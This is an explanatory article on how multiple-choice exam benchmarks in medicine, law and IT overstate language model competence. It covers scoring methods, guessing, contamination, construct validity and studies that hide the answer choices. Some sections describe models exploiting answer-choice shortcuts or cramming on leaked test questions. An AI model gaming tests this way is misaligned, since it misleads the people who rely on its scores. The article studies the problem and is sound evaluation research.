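# Why multiple-choice exam benchmarks overstate what language models can do

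## Exam benchmarks and how they are scored

An exam benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions, taken from or modelled on a licensing or certification exam, that researchers use to score language models. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers give the model each question with its answer choices and report the percentage of its picks that match the recorded answers. Most of the exams come from medicine, law and information technology, where people must pass them to practise or earn a certificate, so developers and journalists have often treated a high score as evidence of professional competence. Whether they are right to do so depends a good deal on how researchers build and mark the tests.

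### Where the questions come from

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces multiple choice to a 1914 reading test in Kansas and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. Marking by hand limited its use at first, but once machines could do the marking, it spread to schools, university admissions and driving tests. Researchers working on language software later borrowed questions from human exams because answering them seemed to require both understanding language and knowing facts.

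The best-known collection of multiple-choice questions for language models is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled from free online sources and described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and for a licensing exam in psychology. They chose multiple choice to make the test "simple-to-evaluate", because text that a model writes is notoriously hard to grade and has no standard metric.

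Medicine soon had its own benchmarks. Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), using questions from real and mock medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. They deleted one wrong choice at random from each American and mainland Chinese question, leaving four. This raised the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, from 20% to 25%. Many of the scores reported in the news come from the 12,723 American questions, usually called MedQA-USMLE. *MedMCQA* (2022) added questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) added more than 68,000 from the Chinese licensing exam.

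In law, the usual source is the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. It has about 200 questions and typically counts for half of the mark; essays and a practical task make up the rest. Bommarito and Katz explain in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) that most of the exam's multiple-choice questions describe a fictional situation in which some details matter and others only distract.

Information technology certification exams are a newer source of benchmark questions. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) uses 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), partly because the syllabus, questions and answers are all public. It leaves out the essay questions, which the board uses for its two highest levels of difficulty, and keeps the questions that are easiest to mark. For *CyberCertBench*, a cybersecurity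 benchmark, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected questions from exam-preparation websites and checked the answers by hand. The questions cover certificates from the network companies Cisco and Fortinet, and ISA/IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial control systems. Users of these websites tend to post questions they found hard or surprising, so the collection is not a random sample of the real exams.

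The format is attractive because marking is cheap and objective, and because human scores already exist. Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, argue that the uniform structure of licensing exams allows objective comparison across models, languages and countries. But studies use different human figures for comparison. Ul Haq and Cabot use a pass mark of 65%, and Keppler and colleagues one of about 80%. Bommarito and Katz compare their model with the average bar student, who gets 68% right. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both a test-taker at the 95th percentile of the USMLE, who gets about 87%, and paid non-specialists recruited online, who averaged 34.5% across MMLU. "Human level" can therefore mean the level of the weakest candidate who passes, of one of the best, or of someone with no specialist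 training.

### The parts of an item

Test-makers call a question together with its choices an item. The one below is invented, in the style of a medical licensing exam.

> A 58-year-old man wakes with severe pain, redness and swelling at the base of his big toe. Fluid drawn from the joint contains needle-shaped crystals. What is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> - A. Septic arthritis
> - B. Gout
> - C. Rheumatoid arthritis
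> - D. Osteoarthritis

The stem is the description of the patient and the question about him. The four diagnoses are the answer choices. The answer key, the choice the benchmark records as correct, is B. The other three choices are distractors, and a good distractor must seem plausible to someone who half knows the subject. Septic arthritis, an infection of the joint, also causes sudden pain and swelling, so a candidate who does not know what the crystals mean could easily pick A.

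Real items are usually longer. The stem of an American question in MedQA averages about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words), while each answer choice averages three or four. Real answer keys are also sometimes wrong. Balepur and colleagues list mislabelled answers, questions with more than one correct choice and questions that lack the context needed to answer them.

### Reading a model's answer

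To score a language model on a multiple-choice exam, researchers have to decide what counts as its answer, since it doesn't mark a box on a sheet as a person would. They do this in two main ways.

One way to score an answer is to compare probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose that on the gout item a model gives 30% to B, 12% to A, 5% to C and 3% to D, and spreads the other half over unrelated words. The scoring program records B and marks the item correct. Only the ranking among the four letters matters, even if the model would have written something else. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the most likely next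 token was "Zygote", but the model got the point because the right letter was the most likely of the four.

The other way to score a model is to let it write and then find the letter in its text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes showing the model all the answer choices and asking it to answer with a letter, "similarly to how a human would." Ul Haq and Cabot told their models to write only the chosen answer. Bommarito and Katz asked for a first, second and third choice and had a program pick out the letters.

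The two methods can give very different scores. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma 7B, a small model, scored 30.2% on MMLU by the probability of its first token and 50.8% by its written answer, while a Mistral model of similar size scored about 53% either way. Scores also depend on how a method is implemented. Hugging Face, which hosts and ranks open models, tested Meta's LLaMA 65B twice on the same MMLU questions. The model scored 63.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 48.8% when it compared the probabilities of the full text of each choice. Two published scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable.

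Reasoning models have largely settled the choice of scoring method. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the probability of a letter as the first token means little, and researchers have to extract the answer from the text. Extraction introduces its own errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that search for set phrases with human readers of the same responses. Agreement (corrected for chance, with 100 as perfect) was 97.9 when the prompt demanded a fixed format and 84.3 when the models explained themselves first. Such programs often miss an answer that a human reader would find, so these errors tend to lower scores. Molfese and colleagues tested only small models, of up to 8 billion parameters. They expected larger models to behave similarly but did not check.

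The score is normally the percentage of questions answered correctly. Some certification questions have several right answers, and studies score these differently. Ul Haq and Cabot gave half marks for one right answer out of two, while Keppler and colleagues gave no marks unless the whole set matched.

### What guessing adds

A model that has no idea of the answer will still usually pick a letter, and some of those picks will be right. The simplest account supposes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share *p* of the answers, and each item has *k* choices, it gets all of the known items right plus one in *k* of the rest:

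expected score = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

A model that can answer half the questions on a four-choice test and picks at random on the rest scores 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, or 62.5%, on average. Random picks add the most, 25 points, when the model can answer none of the questions, and nothing when it can answer all of them. The share of questions a model can answer without guessing is *p* = (*k* × score − 1)/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of choices, so a score of 95% on a four-choice test corresponds to about 93%. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that Bommarito and Katz tested in late 2022, scored 50.3% on a practice bar exam, which by this formula corresponds to about a third of the questions.

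Exam boards have long used the same calculation under the name "correction for guessing". Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the corrected score as *R* − *W*/(*k* − 1), where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong answers and *k* the number of choices per item. Someone who guesses at random on 40 four-choice items can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

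Frary also calls the assumption behind the rule simplistic, because test-takers often cannot name the answer but can rule out a choice or two. On the gout item, someone who knows only that rheumatoid arthritis and osteoarthritis usually come on slowly can drop C and D and guess between the other two. A model that knows half the answers and can always eliminate two distractors on the rest scores 75%, instead of the 62.5% it would get by guessing blindly on the rest. Its corrected score would then be two thirds, although it knows only half the answers.

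GPT-3.5's results on a practice bar exam suggest that it has some skill at ruling out distractors. Bommarito and Katz found the right answer among its top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time. If the model had known a third of the answers and ranked the choices at random on the rest, those figures would have been about 67% and 83%. The differences of four and five points could partly be luck, since they come from a single exam.

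### From the headlines of 2023 to the scores of 2026

Exam passes became news within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By January 2023 the news site Semafor was keeping a list, *Here are all the academic exams ChatGPT has passed (and failed)*. In February *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) reported that the chatbot performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three American medical licensing exams. In March OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a later dispute over GPT-4's percentile. OpenAI's report also included a long table of other exams, from school-leaving tests to sommelier certificates, and it made exam results a normal part of how companies present new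 models.

Scores have since climbed close to the ceiling on some of these tests. On MedQA's American questions, the best system Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7%, and GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in September 2026 for *From Small to Large* (2026). Two of them, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7%. The human pass mark is 60%, and the human expert score is 87%. All fourteen models passed, including one with only 4 billion parameters. The same two models led on the Indian questions of MedMCQA with 83.8%, below the expert score of 90%.

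Results on software testing exams look similar. In March 2026, Ul Haq and Cabot reported testing 60 models on 1,171 questions. Two models, an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, passed all 30 exams, and the best open model passed 27. Results on cybersecurity certificates have been more uneven. Keppler and colleagues found that top models passed the Cisco questions, but only one model passed ISA/IEC 62443, with 81%. None came close to passing Fortinet's product-specific questions, where the best score was 62.4%. The newest models in that comparison date from 2025, so later ones may well have narrowed the gap.

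### Contamination and construct validity

Two terms from testing research describe what could go wrong when someone reads these percentages as competence.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may get the gout item right by remembering "B", as a student who had already seen the exam might. Exam benchmarks are prone to contamination because their makers mostly collect questions from public websites, and developers train models on much of the public web. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of the exam questions it used to test GPT-4 were in the model's training data. OpenAI ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. Bommarito and Katz tried to avoid the problem by buying their practice exam from the bar examiners.

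Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A written driving test may be a valid test of knowledge of road signs but a poor test of driving skill, even if every question is fair and no candidate has seen the questions beforehand.

Frary gives an example of how the format alone can open such a gap. If a pupil correctly spells 85 of 100 words dictated at random from a list of 1,000, it is reasonable to conclude that the pupil can spell about 850 of the words on the list. If the pupil instead picks the right spelling from several options, the score will tend to rise, partly through lucky guesses and partly because people can recognise spellings they could not produce. Subtracting points for guessing corrects only some of the first effect and none of the second. Frary concludes that no theory predicts how large the rise will be, so the only way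 to link a multiple-choice score to a real-world ability is to run the experiment.

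## What defenders and critics say an exam score shows

People who argue about exam benchmarks mostly accept the scores and disagree about what follows from them. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, announced that its model was the first to score over 90% on the USMLE and described the result as surpassing "expert-level performance". No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* gives the assessment specialist's answer to such claims, which is that a score means nothing by itself and only the inferences people draw from it can be right or wrong.

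Researchers take four main positions on what can soundly be inferred from an exam score, and some hold more than one. Nishant Balepur and Rachel Rudinger of the University of Maryland have defended multiple choice as a way to rank models and have also called for its reform. Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking, co-wrote one of the main papers against multiple choice.

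### Exam scores are useful evidence

One practical argument for exam benchmarks is that marking them is cheap and objective. Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher who builds benchmarks, points out that the marking does not require clinical experts.

The questions are also better tested than most that AI researchers write themselves. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) criticise medical exam benchmarks in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, but they acknowledge that exam boards have refined licensing exams over decades by observing how people perform on them. Researchers have studied whether USMLE scores correlate with long-term professional success.

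A defender of exam scores can argue that they rank models correctly without claiming that a model with 90% on a medical exam has 90% of a doctor's ability. Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that benchmarks are useful to science mainly for ranking models. His chief example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used through the 2010s to compare image-recognition programs. A program's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to its accuracy on other photographs, but the better of two programs on ImageNet was usually better on other photographs too. Researchers later built ImageNot, a collection the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the leading designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. If exam benchmarks work like this,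 a hospital could use them to choose between two models, but not to predict how often either would be right about a patient.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. A worse model may rank higher simply because it has "crammed better for the test". He proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it. He also warns about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose model A has a better average rank than model B because it beats B on two tasks out of three. Now add two weak models that rank between them on the third task, where B came first. A drops to fourth place on that task, and B overtakes it on average.

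Rankings also become uninformative when scores bunch together near the maximum. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and that their benchmark scores were too close to show which one to use. Exam benchmarks have the same problem. The standard MedQA test set has 1,273 American questions, so a score of 94.7% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, and a half-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

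Critics point out that models often beat chance when they see only the answer choices, which suggests that they can use shortcuts. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, reply that a model that can use a shortcut doesn't necessarily use it when it can read the question. To check, they assembled pairs of questions with the same two choices but different correct answers. In one pair, the choices are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that looked only at the choices would answer both questions the same way and get exactly one right, so a model that owed its rank to shortcuts should fall sharply on these pairs. None of the twelve models did, and Balepur and Rudinger conclude that multiple choice may still rank models'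 knowledge reliably.

They used questions about common sense and school science, and they assume without testing that the result carries over to benchmarks such as MMLU. Comparing rankings also can't reveal an advantage that every model shares. If shortcuts added ten points to every score, the ranking would stay the same even though every score was too high.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) extends this defence by examining what reasoning models wrote when they saw only the answer choices. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out choices that were false in themselves, or worked out what the missing question probably was. Students with partial knowledge do much the same, and much of this reasoning draws on knowledge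 that the exam is supposed to test. The researchers treat the written steps only as soft evidence, because those steps may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

### Multiple choice is flawed but repairable

The fullest case for reform is by Balepur, Rudinger and Jordan Boyd-Graber (2025). They concede a lot to the critics. Choosing the best answer tests whether a model can validate an answer, which they regard as a separate skill from generating one, and users seldom ask models to do this. They estimate from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that only about 7% of requests involve evaluating or comparing something. They also think multiple choice mostly reaches the lower levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals from recalling facts up to creating something new. Multiple-choice questions that test analysis or judgement are hard to write.

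Some critics would still keep the multiple-choice format for testing comprehension and the ability to check objective facts. Some useful work requires only these skills, such as sorting search results or grading another model's answers.

Balepur and colleagues mainly argue that many of the faults in multiple-choice benchmarks come from how AI researchers build their datasets, and that educators have dealt with the same faults before. Exam boards rewrite their exams so that candidates can't learn the answers in advance, and they check new questions against written rules on ambiguity and implausible wrong options. Human exams rarely penalize wrong guesses, partly because penalties make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues don't see that as a reason to avoid penalties when testing language models.

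Educators also have statistical tools for finding bad questions. When only one of twenty models gets a question right, the question is probably hard if that model is the strongest, but the answer key may well be wrong if it is the weakest. The count of correct answers is the same in both cases. Educators can distinguish them with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the skill of each test-taker.

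One alternative to multiple choice is to give models typical user requests and have people or other models judge the responses. Balepur and colleagues welcome this approach but think it can't replace multiple choice yet, because it is difficult to extend to every field that now has a multiple-choice benchmark, and its scores are subjective, hard to reproduce, and easy for developers to game. They suggest two compromises that keep most of the convenience of multiple choice: asking for a short answer without showing the choices, and asking the model to justify its choice.

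The educators' rules may improve exam benchmarks less than benchmarks that AI researchers write from scratch. Boards already apply such rules to licensing questions, so any shortcut left in a real exam is one the rules didn't prevent, perhaps because they were written with human candidates in mind. But many benchmark questions come from preparation websites, which don't have to follow the rules, and a careful review could remove many faults from those questions.

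### Picking an answer is a different task from producing one

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) think better questions would not fix the main problem with multiple-choice tests. These tests give the model a correct answer alongside several wrong ones, so it only has to pick out the correct one. Without the options, it would have to produce a correct answer itself.

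They compare the difficulty of these tasks by asking which ability brings another with it:

- Someone who can check any single answer can pass any multiple-choice test, by checking each choice in turn. The reverse isn't true. The test guarantees that one of the choices is right, so a person may be good at finding the best of four and still fail to notice that a lone answer is wrong.
- If a question has only one correct answer, someone who can produce it can also check other people's answers, by comparing them with their own. Being able to check answers doesn't make it easy to produce one, since a person might have to go through a vast number of candidates before finding one that passes.
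- If a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts: a bigger board is easier to hit, but it can still be hard to say exactly where its edge runs.

Most licensing questions ask for a single best answer, so producing the answer should be at least as hard as picking it. The invented gout question shows why producing it can be harder. Pseudogout is another joint disease caused by crystals, but its crystals are typically small rhomboids instead of needles. A model that can't tell the two diseases apart will still choose "gout", because pseudogout isn't on the list. Without the list, it might well give the wrong diagnosis.

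Calculation questions make the difference easier to see. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that calculated a badly wrong value and then selected the nearest listed choice, which happened to be correct. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its result was not among the choices.

People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it, as in Frary's spelling example. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) adds that many clinical tasks require a doctor to recall and combine information without a list of options. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe three ways a model can reach the correct letter: reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the choices, or remembering the question from its training. All three produce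 the same score, but only the first gives much reason to trust the model with a new patient.

Chandak and colleagues also reply to the argument from ranking. They accept that a test could exaggerate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. But when they removed the choices and graded the written answers, the order changed. Several models tuned for conversation moved up, and some openly released models that had done well on multiple choice dropped. Hardt co-wrote the paper, so it applies his own standard: if the aim is to rank models by how well they produce answers, the test should make them produce answers.

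The critics who recommend replacing multiple choice with answer matching acknowledge limits to their criticism. They agree with Balepur and Rudinger that a model does not always exploit a shortcut just because one exists. They also think multiple choice was a reasonable compromise until recently, because older models were too unreliable at answer matching. And many exam questions make no sense without their choices ("Which of the following is true?"), so converting them to free-response questions requires rewriting them.

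### Professional exams are the wrong instrument

Removing the answer choices from a bar exam question does not make it more like a lawyer's work. In March 2023, after OpenAI had promoted GPT-4 with its exam results, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observed in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standard way. Language models are especially good at subject knowledge, so these exams make them look more capable of professional work than they are.

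An exam that covers only a small part of a job can still be a useful test of a person. Alaa and colleagues describe licensing exams as proxies for human readiness, as the SAT, an American university admissions test, is a proxy for success at university. Candidates for a medical licence have usually spent years in lectures and on hospital wards, and those who learned enough to pass have usually learned much else too. Nobody has shown that the same skills occur together in a language model. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat an example from zoology. Every animal is born, lives for a while and dies, and a biology exam won't include that because every student knows it. Someone who runs a laboratory or a farmyard needs to know it, but a model's exam score is no evidence that the model does.

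Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. A model trained on old exam questions may therefore improve more on new ones than at legal work. On this view, removing exact copies of the test questions from the training data doesn't stop the score from overstating the model's legal ability.

Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, has made this case about medicine in a 2025 NEJM AI article with colleagues and in a paper she co-wrote with Alaa. In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, she said that researchers use medical exams because they are the easiest tests to get hold of, and that optimism about the results is now leading people to try these systems on real patients. The exams cover what physicians know but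 leave out much of what nurses and other staff know. They also don't test tasks that hospitals want AI to do, such as summarising a doctor's notes. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, cites a similar finding that in law, the abilities that would make the most difference are the hardest to measure.

Whoever writes an exam question has also done part of the work for the model by deciding what to ask and which evidence to include. Alaa and colleagues note that the patient descriptions in MedQA contain little beyond what a candidate needs to answer the question, while real patient records are full of irrelevant detail. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* makes the same criticism of cybersecurity tests and argues that choosing the question and the evidence is the hardest part of an analyst's job. (A SOC is a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks.)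 The tests also don't penalize wrong answers or give the model credit for saying that it needs to check something first. SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, which sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how far security teams trust AI models. But its point about who chooses the question is easy to verify from the tests.

These critics disagree about what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor would study professionals who use AI in their work. Alaa and colleagues want to keep benchmarks, because most researchers can't install a model in a hospital to see how it performs. They propose that hospitals check each benchmark against their own patient records and publish only the result, so no patient data has to leave the hospital. Researchers could then rank the benchmarks as well as the models.

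Some of the 2023 criticism also relied on GPT-4's weaknesses, and models have improved enormously since then. The argument about exams does not depend on models being weak, because a model's bar exam score might be poor evidence of its legal ability even if it were an excellent lawyer.

OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the USMLE. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski asks whether, if the tool had done badly, people would have dismissed the exam as unrealistic or taken the result as a sign of weakness. If a failing score would be evidence that a model is weak, a passing score has to be at least weak evidence that it is capable.

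The more often incompetent models pass an exam, the weaker a pass is as evidence of competence. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an even chance of being fit for clinical work, and that 99% of fit models and 80% of unfit ones would pass. A pass then raises the probability that the model is fit from 50% to only about 55%, while a failure lowers it to about 5%. A critic can therefore treat failures as strong evidence and passes as weak evidence without being inconsistent. If only 10% of unfit models would pass, a pass would raise the probability to about 91%, and the defenders would be right to treat it as strong evidence.

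### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can test:

1. How far does a model's accuracy fall when it has to write the answer without seeing the choices? Chandak and colleagues expect a large fall that changes the ranking. A small, even fall would favour the defenders.
2. How often can a model find the right choice without seeing the question, and does it get there by shortcuts or by knowing the subject?
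3. Does a model still do well when someone changes the answer choices, for example by replacing the correct one with "none of the other answers"? A model that knows the answer should cope.
4. How much does a model gain from having seen exam questions in training? If some models gain much more than others, even the ranking is unreliable.
5. How much of a score comes from easy questions and from following simple instructions about how to answer, and how low is the pass mark? These affect how many unfit models would pass.
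6. Do the educators' repairs work on language models, or do new shortcuts replace the old ones?
7. Do models with higher exam scores do better professional work? If they reliably do, exam scores are useful whatever their other faults. If they don't, even a perfectly repaired exam is a poor guide to whom or what to trust with the job.

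## How far accuracy falls when the answer choices are hidden

Researchers can measure how much a model gains from the answer choices by asking it the same questions with and without them. In the free-response version, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. Accuracy usually falls by 10 to 40 percentage points. Part of the drop occurs because the model can no longer pick the right choice by luck, and part may come from questions that nobody could answer without the choices.

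### Twelve models on medical exam questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 2,576 questions, with and without the answer choices, to twelve recent models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a bank of practice cases for the American medical licensing exam. They left out a fourth benchmark whose answers are always "yes", "no" or "maybe", because a model can guess those choices even when it can't see them.

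Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the answer choices to 50.9% without them. Every model did worse without the choices, with drops ranging from 23.9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 40.0 for MedGemma 4B, a small Google model trained for medicine. The drop was largest on MedMCQA, from 76.3% to 40.7%. On MedQA, the average fell from 88.0% to 59.3%, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94.7% to 76.5%.

These lower scores can't be compared with the human pass mark or expert score, because both of those are based on people who could see the choices. Doctors would presumably do worse without the choices too, but Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't test any.

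A correct free-response answer may use different words from the answer key. On the gout question, for example, "podagra" (gout of the big toe) should count as correct. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge. They gave it the question, the recorded answer and the tested model's answer, and had it grade whether the two answers meant the same thing.

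A judge that is too strict would exaggerate the drop, so the researchers checked the judge's verdicts. The judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct hidden choice word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. Across all answers, the accepted ones contained on average 71% of the words in the answer key, with rarer words counting for more, while the rejected ones contained 21%. An outside expert reviewed 50 verdicts and agreed with 49. The other was a borderline acceptance, in which the model had written "DNA damage" and the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

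The expert agreed with all 25 of the rejections in the sample, but a sample that small would contain no errors about one time in 25 even if 12% of the judge's rejections were wrong. In that case, mean free-response accuracy would be about 57% instead of 51%. The expert was also a veterinarian, and saw the judge's verdict and reasons before giving an opinion, which may have encouraged agreement. Even so, harsh marking probably explains no more than about 6 of the 31 lost points.

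### How much of the drop is lost guesses

Hiding the choices lowers the score even of a model that uses them only to guess blindly. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, propose a measure that allows for this. They call it exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is accuracy with the choices, A_FT is accuracy without them, and k is the number of choices.

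The formula follows from the guessing model's expected score, p + (1 − p)/k, where p is the share of answers known. If a model knows exactly the answers it can write unaided, p equals A_FT, and the expected multiple-choice score is A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k, or 1/k + A_FT(k − 1)/k. Subtracting this from the observed score, A_MC, gives E, the number of points by which the model exceeds the score expected from its unaided knowledge and random guessing.

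The twelve medical models scored 82.3% when they could see the four answer choices and 50.9% when the choices were hidden, a drop of about 31 points. Blind guessing accounts for about 12 of those points, because guessing on the 49.1% of questions the models couldn't answer unaided would get a quarter of them right. That would raise the score from 50.9% to about 63%, which leaves about 19 points that guessing doesn't explain.

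That 19-point drop is large. If the models still got right every question they could answer without the choices, they must have picked the right choice on about 64% of the others. A test-taker who always ruled out two of the three wrong choices and then guessed would get only 50%.

Raman and colleagues interpret a positive E as accuracy that relies on the choices instead of underlying knowledge. This seems too strong, because recognising the right diagnosis or ruling out a wrong one can also take medical knowledge. E measures how much the choices help beyond luck, but it doesn't separate help that draws on medical knowledge from shortcuts.

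The gap was smaller in a test of news questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about events that the BBC had reported the same day. On one day in April 2026, they compared 850 pairs of answers, with and without answer choices. Accuracy was 86.9% with five choices and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three judge models marked the answers. All three judges agreed on 94.7% of the answers. With five choices, guessing accounts for about 6 of the 16 lost points, which leaves an E of about 10.

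### Which models lose most

The table shows the results for Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models, with E calculated from their figures.

| Model | With choices (%) | Without choices (%) | Drop (points) | E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 15 |
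| Ministral 8B | 72.6 | 41.2 | 31.3 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5 | 53.4 | 31.2 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6 | 58.9 | 29.7 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9 | 60.0 | 28.9 | 19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 15 |

Weaker models tend to lose more points. The smaller model of each pair lost 33 points on average and the larger one about 30. Suzgun and colleagues saw the same tendency. GPT-4o mini, their weakest chatbot, lost 22 points, while Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11.

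Much of this difference is due to guessing. A weaker model guesses on more questions, so it has more points from lucky guesses to lose. Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly 9 points more than GPT-5.6 Luna, but both have an E of about 15.

Guessing also explains why multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are, a result that Nananukul and Kejriwal emphasise. The larger models led by 13.4 points without the choices and by 10.1 with them. Blind guessing on a four-choice test shrinks any gap in knowledge by a quarter, which would reduce a 13.4-point lead to 10.05. The wider gap still matters to a hospital choosing a small model to run on its own computers, but these results don't suggest that small models are especially good at using the choices.

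The two MedGemma models are a different case because they have the highest E even though they lost the most accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the answer choices than general models do. If so, exam scores would be most misleading for the models built for doctors.

Another possible explanation is that these models reasoned less when they couldn't see the choices. Nananukul and Kejriwal report how many tokens each model used, counting both the prompt and the response. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with the choices but only about 180 without them. The questions average 82 words, so it can't have written much more than its answer. Qwen 3.5 9B, which has the next-highest E, went from about 5,700 tokens to about 530. These comparisons are rough because the prompts for the two formats differed and the multiple-choice figures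 include the fourth benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B was also very brief without the choices, yet its E is among the lowest, so brevity can't be the whole explanation.

A second medical study did not find that medical models depend more on the answer choices than general models do. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases to diagnose, revealing each case in stages over a conversation. Average accuracy was 76.9% with the choices and 57.0% without them. On the MedQA cases, the four medical models lost about 15 points on average and the three general models lost about 21. MedGemma 27B lost 11 points, from 75.3% to 64.2%, but it had lost 36 on Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedQA questions. These results are too far apart to conclude yet that medical training makes a model more dependent on the choices.

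### Reasoning before and after seeing the choices

Raman and colleagues looked at when a model does its reasoning. They tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks that included MMLU, school mathematics and economics. They compared three main formats:

- The model sees the stem and the choices together, reasons step by step, and picks a choice.
- The model sees only the stem, reasons step by step, and writes its own answer.
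- The model reasons about the stem alone. The researchers then show it the choices, and it has to name a letter immediately.

A program graded the written answers by checking whether two numbers or formulas were equal. This avoids the doubts about judge models, but it limits the free-response results to questions whose answers a program can check, which are mostly calculations.

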